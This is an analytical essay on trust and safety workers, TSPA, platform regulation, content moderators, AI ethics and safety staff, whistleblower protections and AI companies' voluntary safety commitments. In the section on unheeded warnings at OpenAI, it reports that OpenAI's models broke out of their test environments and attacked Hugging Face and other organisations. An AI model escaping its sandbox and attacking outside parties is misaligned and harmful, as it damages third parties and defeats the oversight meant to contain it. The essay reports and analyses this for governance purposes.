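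### What TSPA can and cannot do

TSPA admits people who work in trust and safety, students who hope to, and staff of universities and civil society groups who focus on the subject. Members pay dues, and TSPA's *What We Do* invites organisations to sponsor its events. Citron and Waldman put the membership at more than 2,000, and TSPA's *About Us* estimates that over 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide, so at most about one worker in 50 belongs.

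Sponsorship gives the association a reason not to offend employers. Evans, a former TikTok employee who wrote for the children's charity 5Rights, urges trust and safety organisations to consider whether their funding limits their freedom to act for members. This is a reason for caution but does not show that a sponsor has interfered.

Volunteers from the field wrote TSPA's curriculum, which explains the field's main terms and practices. It is probably the association's most useful product for newcomers, but nobody has to study it. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) notes that the work requires no formal education, training or licence. According to Evans, the field has not agreed on how long new moderators should work under supervision before they remove content on their own.

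The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) can punish members only for their conduct within its community. Its *Code of Conduct* covers TSPA events, chat groups and other activities, and forbids harassment, plagiarism and leaks of confidential discussions. Penalties range from a warning to loss of membership. A speaker who disparages another company in a talk can lose the right to speak at TSPA events. The code does not cover decisions members make at work, such as approving a dangerous product, but it forbids them from doing anything in the community that could put their employer or their job at risk.

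TSPA says in its antitrust policy that it does not try to influence its corporate supporters' trust and safety policies or make anyone follow uniform standards. Competition law explains only part of this caution. Rival platforms that agreed through an association on whom to ban could be sued, but accountants and doctors have long had codes that govern what individual members do at work.

TSPA membership also gives an employee little financial reason to refuse a bad order. Its value (V in the earlier model) is limited to some contacts, events and a job board, and obeying adds almost no risk of losing it (p) because the code does not penalise anyone for following an employer's instructions. A bad reputation among colleagues may deter employees more, since many of those colleagues will later work for other companies that are hiring.

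Evans proposes a code of practice that would put users' interests, especially children's, above the employer's. It would also address conflicts of interest such as company shares, which give safety staff a financial interest in growth they may need to slow. Such a code would probably change little on its own, given that reading the ACM's code made no measurable difference to software developers' choices. Evans also proposes that companies keep a written record whenever executives reject safety advice, which seems more promising, provided a regulator can demand to see the records.

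### Do platforms' rules follow TSPA's categories?

An association without formal power could still influence companies if they copied its definitions. *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards* (Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared TSPA's categories of abuse with the published rules of 12 livestreaming platforms and found significant agreement, strongest at Twitch and YouTube. The categories only partly covered the rules of AfreecaTV, a Korean livestreaming service, and of sites for live sexual performances.

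This agreement is weak evidence of TSPA's influence. Twitch and YouTube had detailed rules years before the association existed, and practitioners wrote its curriculum from what they knew. The categories may match because TSPA's volunteers described what large American platforms already did. Similar laws and advertisers could also have led platforms to similar rules without TSPA.

The gaps fit the same explanation. Most social networks ban nudity, so people who have worked only at those networks may not think of the detailed rules that a site selling sexual performances needs. Regulators or new companies that treat TSPA's categories as a complete list could overlook whole kinds of platform.

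Researchers could learn more by comparing platforms' archived rules from before and after TSPA published its categories, to see whether platforms then added categories they had lacked, in similar words. This comparison would still measure only written rules, and a platform can keep a rule against harassment while dismissing the people who enforce it.

### What staff report about their authority

For a long time, academics wrote little about trust and safety staff. In *Bridging Theory & Practice*, Knittel and Menking reviewed 75 academic works on online harassment and cyberbullying. Forty-five gathered data from users or studied what users had posted, and ten looked at people who help to moderate, such as volunteers. None examined posts that a platform had already removed, so research of this kind can count a trust and safety team's failures but not its successes.

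Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current or former trust and safety staff, mostly managers and directors, in 2023 and 2024. The most common reason they gave for doing the job was to protect users. One recalled a Saudi woman who asked the company to take down material about her driving a car, when this was illegal for women there. Staff looked for a way to remove it because leaving it online could have got her killed, even though it might also have seemed like support for her cause.

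Many interviewees felt responsible for harm they lacked the authority to prevent. Other departments saw them as a cost, or as people who blocked new products. An earlier project by Shulruff, *Trust & Safety*, drew on about 300 job advertisements and 15 interviews. Companies recruited people who cared about users and knew how badly others could behave, but these recruits felt out of place among colleagues who thought less about risk. Shulruff concluded that this mismatch did more damage to their wellbeing than disturbing content alone.

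Interviewees have good reason to describe their motives generously. Shulruff and Menking's interviews were also part of a history project run by TSPA's sister foundation, and all but two of the interviewees still worked in technology, so people who had left in frustration are mostly missing. Shulruff and Menking acknowledge that Denyer Willis, who interviewed 64 staff and observed a cross-company group, found them focused mainly on protecting their employers. Both findings could be true, since an employee who wants to protect users can still learn to propose only what the employer will accept.

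### Colleagues and advertisers

Norms spread between companies mostly without an association. The lawyers Nicole Wong and Alex Macgillivray both worked for Google and Twitter, and many others made similar moves. Wong has said that the founders of the dominant platforms grew up with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, and built its ideas into their products. Companies also watched how their competitors dealt with the same problems. Both the normative and the mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described seem to have been present years before TSPA existed.

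Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte argue in *Trust and Safety's Blindspots* (2025) that platforms banned far more speech than legislators required because they wanted the largest possible audience and content that would not embarrass advertisers. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook as part of the Stop Hate for Profit campaign. But Facebook's revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier because millions of smaller advertisers kept buying ads.

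Large advertisers also had a group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which defined the kinds of content brands should avoid. In August 2024 X, formerly Twitter, sued the group over what X called an illegal boycott, and its parent federation closed it within days. The group's members spent money that the platforms wanted, which gave it leverage TSPA has never had, but it still could not survive a determined platform owner and the cost of a lawsuit.

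### Owners and the layoffs from 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon cut its workforce by half, including nearly a third of its trust and safety team. He also restored more than 6,000 banned accounts. Blackwell cites research in which the average proportion of hate speech quadrupled in the following weeks. The staff cuts, the restored accounts and users testing the new owner's limits all overlapped in that period, so the figure does not measure how much hate speech the staff had been preventing. The increase does suggest that one owner can quickly undo norms that a team spent years building.

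Other companies made cuts without a change of owner. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) reports that several dissolved or sharply reduced their trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, along with teams working on AI ethics. Twitch had promised in 2021 to hire more moderation staff, but in 2023 it laid off many of its trust and safety employees, according to ADL's *Livestreaming Violence*. Twitch's rules were one of the two sets that best matched TSPA's categories, but this did not protect its trust and safety staff from layoffs.

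Even a strong licensing board does not prevent layoffs, but a hospital that dismisses its nurses must hire other licensed nurses or close the ward. No comparable rule applied to platforms that dismissed trust and safety staff. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) could help dismissed staff find new jobs, but this did nothing for users of the platforms they had left.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme, cut back automated detection of harmful posts and move trust and safety teams from California to Texas. It ended fact-checking in the United States first and kept it elsewhere for the time being. European law may have been one reason, but Meta also had to build a replacement system, in which users add notes to misleading posts, before extending it to other countries.

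Citron and Waldman suggest that trust and safety workers form an independent union to bargain for job security. A union could make dismissals expensive, which TSPA does not attempt to do. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, likes the idea but thinks it would be difficult, because the American agency that protects union organising has been too weak to help. It is also hard to start a union at a company with a falling headcount.

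### Duties under European and British law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives trust and safety staff some of the backing their association lacks. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also have compliance officers who are independent of the business, and they can remove the head of that team only with top management's approval. This protection is weaker than a data protection officer's, because top management can still agree to dismiss the head of compliance.

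| Question | DTSP's framework | Digital Services Act, largest platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Can firms stay outside? | Yes | No, if they serve enough people in the EU |
| Who inspects? | The company, for its own use | An auditor the company chooses and pays, and the European Commission |
| Who learns the result? | The company | The public, apart from confidential details |
| What is the penalty? | None | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
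| Which outside power backs it? | None so far | The European Commission |

The audit has the same weakness as audits of company accounts, because the platform chooses its own auditor. Britain's Online Safety Act also makes platforms assess risks but does not require a yearly audit. The regulator, Ofcom, can audit a company itself or make the company pay for a report by an expert Ofcom has chosen or approved. This avoids the auditor's dependence on its client, but only for companies that Ofcom decides to examine. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

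Citron and Waldman fear that such laws are turning trust and safety into compliance, so that the occupation survives but paperwork replaces joint efforts to make platforms safer. Their argument extends Waldman's earlier one about privacy and Edelman's still earlier one about employment law. Jackson replies that AI spam, fake nude images and violent hate speech have grown recently because companies no longer feared the consequences, not because of too much regulation. Jackson adds that social pressure and the threat of regulation led to many of the field's most important achievements.

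Jackson's objection is persuasive for the United States, where owners chose to make the sharpest reversals and no comparable federal law applied. Citron and Waldman may still be right about Europe. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte found that most companies' first audited reports listed their existing trust and safety programmes as the measures the law requires. This could be relabelling, with no benefit to users. It could also protect the programmes, because a company that has told a regulator it relies on a team will find it harder to explain dissolving it.

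The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading account verification, an inadequate advertising archive and inadequate data access for researchers. None of these charges required the Commission to decide which posts X should have removed. Procedural failures are easier to prove than poor moderation, so platforms may put their effort into procedure even if users would gain more from better moderation.

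### The visa instruction of December 2025

In December 2025 Reuters reported that the US State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas had worked in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. The department told staff to try to refuse visas to anyone responsible for, or complicit in, the "censorship" of protected speech in the United States.

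The instruction put individual workers at risk for their employers' decisions. An engineer from India who had spent a year removing scams might have to persuade an official that the work was not censorship. Some people would sensibly leave the job off their CV or avoid the field. The shared professional name that had helped these workers find one another also made them easier for officials to identify.

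The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) keeps members' names and employers confidential because people who feel wronged by a platform sometimes threaten its staff. This doesn't protect members who apply for visas, since applicants have to disclose their past jobs. TSPA had also promised not to lobby, although professional bodies usually do so when a government threatens their members. The promise probably made it easier to attract members and sponsors with different politics, but it left TSPA poorly prepared for a government that regarded trust and safety work itself as political.

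### Moderators who work for contractors

Many of the people who review posts work for contractors such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs rather than for the platform, often in countries with lower wages. A typical moderator judges hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, under policies that change frequently. Evans cites press reports that some Facebook moderators in Africa took home as little as $1.50 an hour, and that some TikTok moderators in Colombia earned about £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 in Britain.

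In research that Evans describes, moderators in Britain found their daily targets unmanageable, made mistakes as a result and then lost bonuses because of them. Their employers' incentives worked against accuracy, which any professional standard would have to protect.

Contracted moderators have even less say than the staff who appear in most studies. Shulruff and Menking's list of roles shows only three interviewees who had worked for a contractor, in either current or earlier jobs, and Shulruff's earlier project excluded such jobs. TSPA is open to practitioners, but a conference in California is of limited use to a moderator in Nairobi earning a few dollars a day. Evans recommends cheaper membership and minimum health standards that cover every moderator, regardless of location or employer.

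Courts and unions have so far offered moderators more than the professional association has. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2023 moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union. But a platform can respond to a union by moving the contract to another country, so minimum standards would probably need to bind the platform as well as the contractor.

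### Human rights law as a possible standard

Evans wants the occupation to have a duty to keep users safe. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte think it already favours safety too much, and that international human rights law should counterbalance this. They base their argument on the United Nations' guiding principles on business, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, including freedom of expression. A platform's rules would then need to be clear and predictable, and staff would have to justify removing a post as well as leaving it up.

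Following the Inter-American human rights standard would change some moderation decisions. Under that standard, which applies in much of Latin America, a state may punish hateful speech only if it is linked to violence or a call for imminent lawless action. European courts allow wider restrictions, and platforms' global rules are generally closer to the European approach. A moderator who removes a Brazilian user's insulting but non-violent post may therefore be applying a stricter rule than the Brazilian government could impose under the Inter-American standard.

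Human rights law is hard to apply to platforms, partly because it mainly binds states, which can imprison people, while a platform can only remove posts and accounts. A knitting forum should be free to ban political arguments. The case for applying human rights law is stronger when a platform is so large that losing an account shuts someone out of public debate. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte also accept that the UN principles don't make companies legally liable, and that human rights standards often don't clearly resolve hard questions. Because Europe and Latin America differ, a global company would still have to choose between their approaches.

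Companies can also adopt the language of human rights without giving anyone the power to enforce those rights. In April 2023, the consultancy BSR published its *Twitch Human Rights Impact Assessment*, which analyzed gaps in Twitch's rules. Twitch laid off staff the same year. An assessment can identify a risk to users, but the company still decides how many people to employ to deal with it.

Human rights advocates have had more success with procedure. In 2018 civil society groups and academics issued the Santa Clara Principles, which called on platforms to publish figures on removals, tell users why they had lost a post or an account, and let them appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act later turned similar demands into law, giving users there a right to an explanation and an appeal. Users in countries without such a law depend on what the platform chooses to offer.

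## AI ethics and AI safety staff without a professional body

AI companies employ ethics staff, who might check whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, and safety staff, who might test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network. None of these people needs a licence, and no professional body can stop them from working or make their employers listen to them.

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics, according to *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethics researcher at Oxford, doubted that such principles would work as well for AI as for medicine, because AI development lacked medicine's common aims, professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

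### Mittelstadt's objections in 2026

Doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them duties that can conflict with an employer's wishes. Mittelstadt found no equivalent for AI developers in private companies, whose main duties are to shareholders. This has changed little, although OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh the public's interests as well as profits, but in general only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), both companies plan to sell shares on the stock market. This may add to the pressure for profit.

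Doctors have also had centuries to work out what good practice is, and they revised their rules after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The codes of the ACM and the IEEE are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers may never meet the people their work harms, and when many teams build one system, it is hard to trace a fault to anyone. AI has had scandals since 2019, but developers have no common body that could turn the lessons into duties.

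Methods have improved more. Companies now use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and they can follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But Mittelstadt wanted evidence that methods work in commercial development, and few of the new ones have been tested as thoroughly as the midwifery laws were.

Accountability has changed most. The ACM and the IEEE can still only expel a member, who can carry on working, but the EU's AI Act and a California law now impose duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Mittelstadt might approve of laws that bind companies rather than individual developers, because he has argued that codes for individuals draw attention away from unethical business models.

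The comparison with medicine is a little unfair to AI, because medicine is a much older profession. When American doctors adopted a national code in 1847, they could not enforce it either, and accountability came later with state licensing. AI developers could follow the same path, but for now they lack the institutions that make medical principles effective.

Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt, then at Harvard, were more hopeful. In the summary of the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (2019), they accept that professional norms can play only a limited role, but see "bottom-up" activity as a source of norms that could support other kinds of accountability. Google employees had provided an example in 2018, when thousands protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop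 AI for weapons. The staff had changed company policy without a professional association, but they had no way to make the change last, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

### How ethics staff got changes made

Ethics staff at technology companies had to invent much of their job. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 of them for *Owning Ethics* (2019), at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most led teams and had a strong background in computer science. The researchers call them "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, the owner of a project oversees it across departments.

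Companies were unsure where to place ethics staff, who might report to the chief technology officer, the chief executive or the head lawyer. One interviewee tried to turn the UN's declaration of human rights into a guideline for screening out customers. Others wanted to include ethics in annual staff reviews, which rewarded revenue, product launches and clicks. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the industry risked absorbing ethics into its older commitments to meritocracy, technical fixes and the market.

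For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom focused on responsible AI. Product teams usually agreed with the interviewees in principle. But companies rewarded those teams for launching products on time and meeting numerical targets, and ethical improvements were hard to express as numbers. Engineers who tried a tool for measuring fairness would ask what score they needed, and often nobody could tell them.

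Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. One, whom the study calls Dave, found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting results to it. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Suggestions were easier to adopt early in a design, but teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

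Appeals to product quality don't always work, because a less harmful product may earn less. The same intern had to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw such proof, and without it the company kept favouring features that increased engagement.

Staff who objected took on the risk themselves. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to act as a whistleblower, without protection, if a problem appeared near a launch. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

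Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out people with especially serious complaints. Neither study measured whether ethics staff made products fairer. Several companies have since cut or dissolved their ethics teams, and those who remain may find it even harder to object. A legal requirement for early review, or a professional code that managers had to respect, would have given ethics staff something besides tact to rely on.

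### What takes the place of an association in AI safety

Many AI safety researchers share a set of ideas as well as an occupation. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field ethnographically by observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They traced its roots largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations. According to Navaie's (2026) summary of their findings in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, close networks and shared jargon give the community influence, but it relies heavily on trust and reputation, and its thinking may become too uniform.

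This normative pressure does not require a formal association. A newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held its first conference in 2025, but it cannot decide who may work in the field. Other institutions do most of what an association would do.

| Institution | What it can withhold or take away | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Grants | Research that AI companies pay for themselves |
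| Fellowships | Training, contacts and a useful line on a CV | People who already have jobs |
| Online forums | Attention and reputation | Decisions inside companies |
| Conferences | A place for a paper | Results that a company publishes on its own website |
| Company policies | Permission to publish, or a job | The executives who write the policies |
| Open letters | Nothing directly, though they can embarrass a company | A company that can tolerate bad publicity |

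Company policy usually matters most for researchers employed by AI companies. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who was leaving OpenAI, had faced problems over research he wanted to publish. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. A doctor who angers one hospital can use the same licence at another, but a safety researcher who wants to study the most advanced models from the inside has few possible employers.

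### A proposed code for safety research

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of eight principles for research that claims to make AI safer. Such research often has to show that something dangerous will not happen, which a good average score on a test cannot establish. Under the code, researchers would publish their plans and data, report failures, match their claims to the evidence, and have an independent team try to refute any major safety claim. The standards would be lightest for exploratory work and strictest for claims that a company uses to justify releasing a model. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but a committee with at least one outside member would have to record the reasons.

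In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. When none of n papers has a feature, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

z² ÷ (n + z²) = 1.96² ÷ (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 27.8%

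So about a quarter of papers could still include independent checks. Navaie also coded the sample alone, and a larger study is under way.

In a separate exercise, one coder scored eight influential papers, published between 2017 and 2023, from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed with 83% of the first coder's scores. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published group averages are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1, or about 0.6 per paper. These averages suggest that authors often took partial steps, such as releasing material that others could use to check their results. Full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty did score zero in every group.

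Navaie acknowledges that a company that adopted the code alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoided. Navaie suggests that conferences require compliance and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Both measures would affect academics more than AI companies, which can pay for their own research and publish it themselves. Navaie's third suggestion, to write the code's requirements into regulation and government purchasing, has a better chance of reaching the companies.

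To discourage empty compliance, Navaie would use a lottery to select some important claims for independent checking. Under the formula for chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, if the lottery picked one claim in ten and the check always exposed a false one, the extra penalty would need to be nine times the benefit of publishing to deter a purely selfish author. Damage to a researcher's reputation might be a large enough penalty, but a correction on a website probably would not be.

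### Unheeded warnings at OpenAI

Safety staff with a sound finding also have to persuade the executives who decide what happens next. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Business Standard. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

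OpenAI replied that it took every safety concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting concerns, and had slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

Staff had made similar complaints before. In 2024 some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, Sun Journal reported. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Other staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to five people cited by AsiaOne. OpenAI eventually responded in August 2026, when a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

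Most of these accounts come from anonymous staff, and journalists seldom report warnings that proved unfounded. It is unclear whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attacks. But The New York Times saw the employees' emails, which are better evidence than memories after an accident. The executives' reply put the release date first, as product managers had done in the interviews by Ali and colleagues.

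A professional body could have helped the two employees. With an agreed standard for monitoring models under test, they could have cited a rule instead of relying on their own judgement. A confidential adviser could have told them whom to contact outside the company. The body might also have called for a law requiring a qualified person to sign off on the riskiest tests. An association as cautious as TSPA would have added little. Even a strong profession can fail, as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron showed.

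### What whistleblower law covers

In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, agreements with their employers limited what they could say, though OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by NZ Herald agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The signatories also pointed out in the letter that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

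California partly closed this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

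A warning about poor monitoring during tests might not meet that threshold. But the Act also protects safety staff who report a breach of the Act, and it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Safety staff who report that their company broke its own framework would therefore not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. Engineers outside the safety team do not get this protection, although California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected breaches of the law.

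European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they may not help someone who works in San Francisco. These laws also deal mainly with retaliation, so an executive can thank an employee for warning about a test, send monthly updates and still run the test on schedule.

### Mathematicians and the same companies

Mathematics is a much older profession than AI safety research, and its members agree far more on what counts as a correct result. Mathematicians are now arguing with some of the companies that employ AI safety researchers about who should get credit for results. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs mathematical papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). By late November,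 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI.

The declaration can have some force within the profession, because mathematicians edit the journals, award the prizes and fill the university posts. A young mathematician who wants a career has good reason to respect their views on authorship. OpenAI needs none of these, and it can publish a computer-checked proof on its own website and expect people to believe it.

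Authorship also shows readers who is accountable for a paper's mistakes. When a company signs a paper, other mathematicians have no named person to question or refuse to work with, and Claude has no career to lose. So an old profession can set norms for its own members and still have little influence over a company that does not need its approval.

### The case against professionalising early

Legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would need training and a licence to build commercial AI products, and professional tribunals could discipline them for malpractice. Sharma expects a licence to make engineers more willing to refuse orders to build more, faster, when doing so would risk malpractice. The model of an employee under pressure supports this prediction if the licence is valuable enough.

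Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because their field is new and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to professionalise, as doing so would force the field to mature. The comparison with midwives supports Choi, because midwives were taught hygiene practices that had been proven to work, and software has no agreed methods to teach. An exam in untested safety methods could give the public false confidence, and it might become outdated while the first candidates were still studying for it.

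This objection is weaker for tasks that do not depend on unsettled science, such as recording safety objections or reporting failed tests honestly. IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* argues that a professional workforce can put responsible governance into practice more nimbly than regulation alone. IAPP sells training and certificates, so it has a financial interest in professionalization. Still, checking records and compliance is more settled work than finding out whether a new kind of model is safe.

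A licensing board would also have to decide whose view of AI risk to teach. Navaie cites a critic, Williams, who warned in 2025 that deference to status among AI alignment researchers could stifle unconventional ideas. If a small circle of like-minded researchers wrote the exam, newcomers would have to learn those researchers' assumptions to get a job. If the largest companies wrote it, they might leave out any standard that their own products failed, and the British consultants' associations show how easily large employers can get what they want.

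Entry requirements would exclude people too. Of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed, 24 had graduate degrees, in subjects from engineering to the humanities. Requiring a computer science degree would exclude some of them, along with independent researchers who find faults in AI systems. Medical reform did similar lasting harm when it closed most of the schools that trained Black doctors.

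Mittelstadt suggested starting by licensing only developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police. This would exclude fewer people and let the exam cover one well-defined use. It would also be easier to enforce, because a police force could refuse to buy a system unless a licensed developer had approved it.

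## Industry bodies of the leading AI companies, 2016 to 2026

Licensing would put pressure on AI companies through their employees. The companies have preferred to make joint promises, through industry bodies or at meetings with governments. They have done so at least five times since 2016, and none of these arrangements set a penalty for breaking a promise. The promises have become more specific, though, and in 2026 three of the leading companies began planning a body that might help check whether they are kept.

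### Two bodies without inspectors

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. It was broader than an ordinary trade body because it also admitted charities and universities. Members endorsed general principles, such as ensuring that AI benefits as many people as possible, but nobody inspected members to see whether they complied. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed the member companies' attitudes. This is only one former member's judgement, but Access Now had seen the partnership from the inside. The partnership has since published guidance on subjects such as labelling AI-generated images, which helps companies that already want to act.

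Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum is a trade body open only to companies that develop frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its founders promised to support safety research, identify good practices and share what they learned with governments. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats and about weaknesses in their models, which is useful because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, the forum doesn't send inspectors to its members.

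### Promises to the White House in 2023

Also in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple in July 2024. The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept the commitments, which included having insiders and outside experts test models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and developing ways of marking AI-generated content.

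*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores measure openness better than they measure safety. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, but the researchers found no public evidence of the protection it had promised. Companies have a good reason to keep the details of their security secret, though they could publish an outside auditor's opinion without revealing those details. Some of the 16 also built products on other companies' models, so parts of the rubric suited them poorly.

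They also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI was already testing models with outside experts before July 2023, and the study had no comparison group of similar companies that had promised nothing. Federal emissions data made such a comparison possible for chemical companies, but no similar public record exists for AI companies' safety practices.

### Promises in Seoul in 2024

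In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to describe the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

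This was a much stronger promise than those of 2023, but each company could set its own threshold, decide whether a model had crossed it, and revise its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company gains little by stopping alone, but such a policy means that one reckless company could weaken the standards of the rest.

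*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept.

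A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement by copying each other, without new science, and a trade body ought to be good at encouraging that. However, the criteria come from older industries, where engineers can estimate how often a valve fails. An AI company that puts a precise number on the risk from a new kind of model may only be guessing.

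For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, among the eight companies in the December 2025 edition. The institute has long campaigned for slower AI development and may prefer strict criteria, but its rankings roughly match those of the other studies, in which the companies that talk most about safety also do best.

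Publicity can embarrass a company that misses a commitment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and 60 British politicians later accused the company of breaking the commitment it made in Seoul. Google disputed this, and the signatories had no body that could settle the disagreement. California's frontier AI law has since made part of that commitment a legal requirement, and also requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days.

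### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

In June 2026 the companies were still asking for a federal system. OpenAI proposed one on 2 June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would write state laws such as California's into federal law and then bar states from making their own. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. By early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing new models, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

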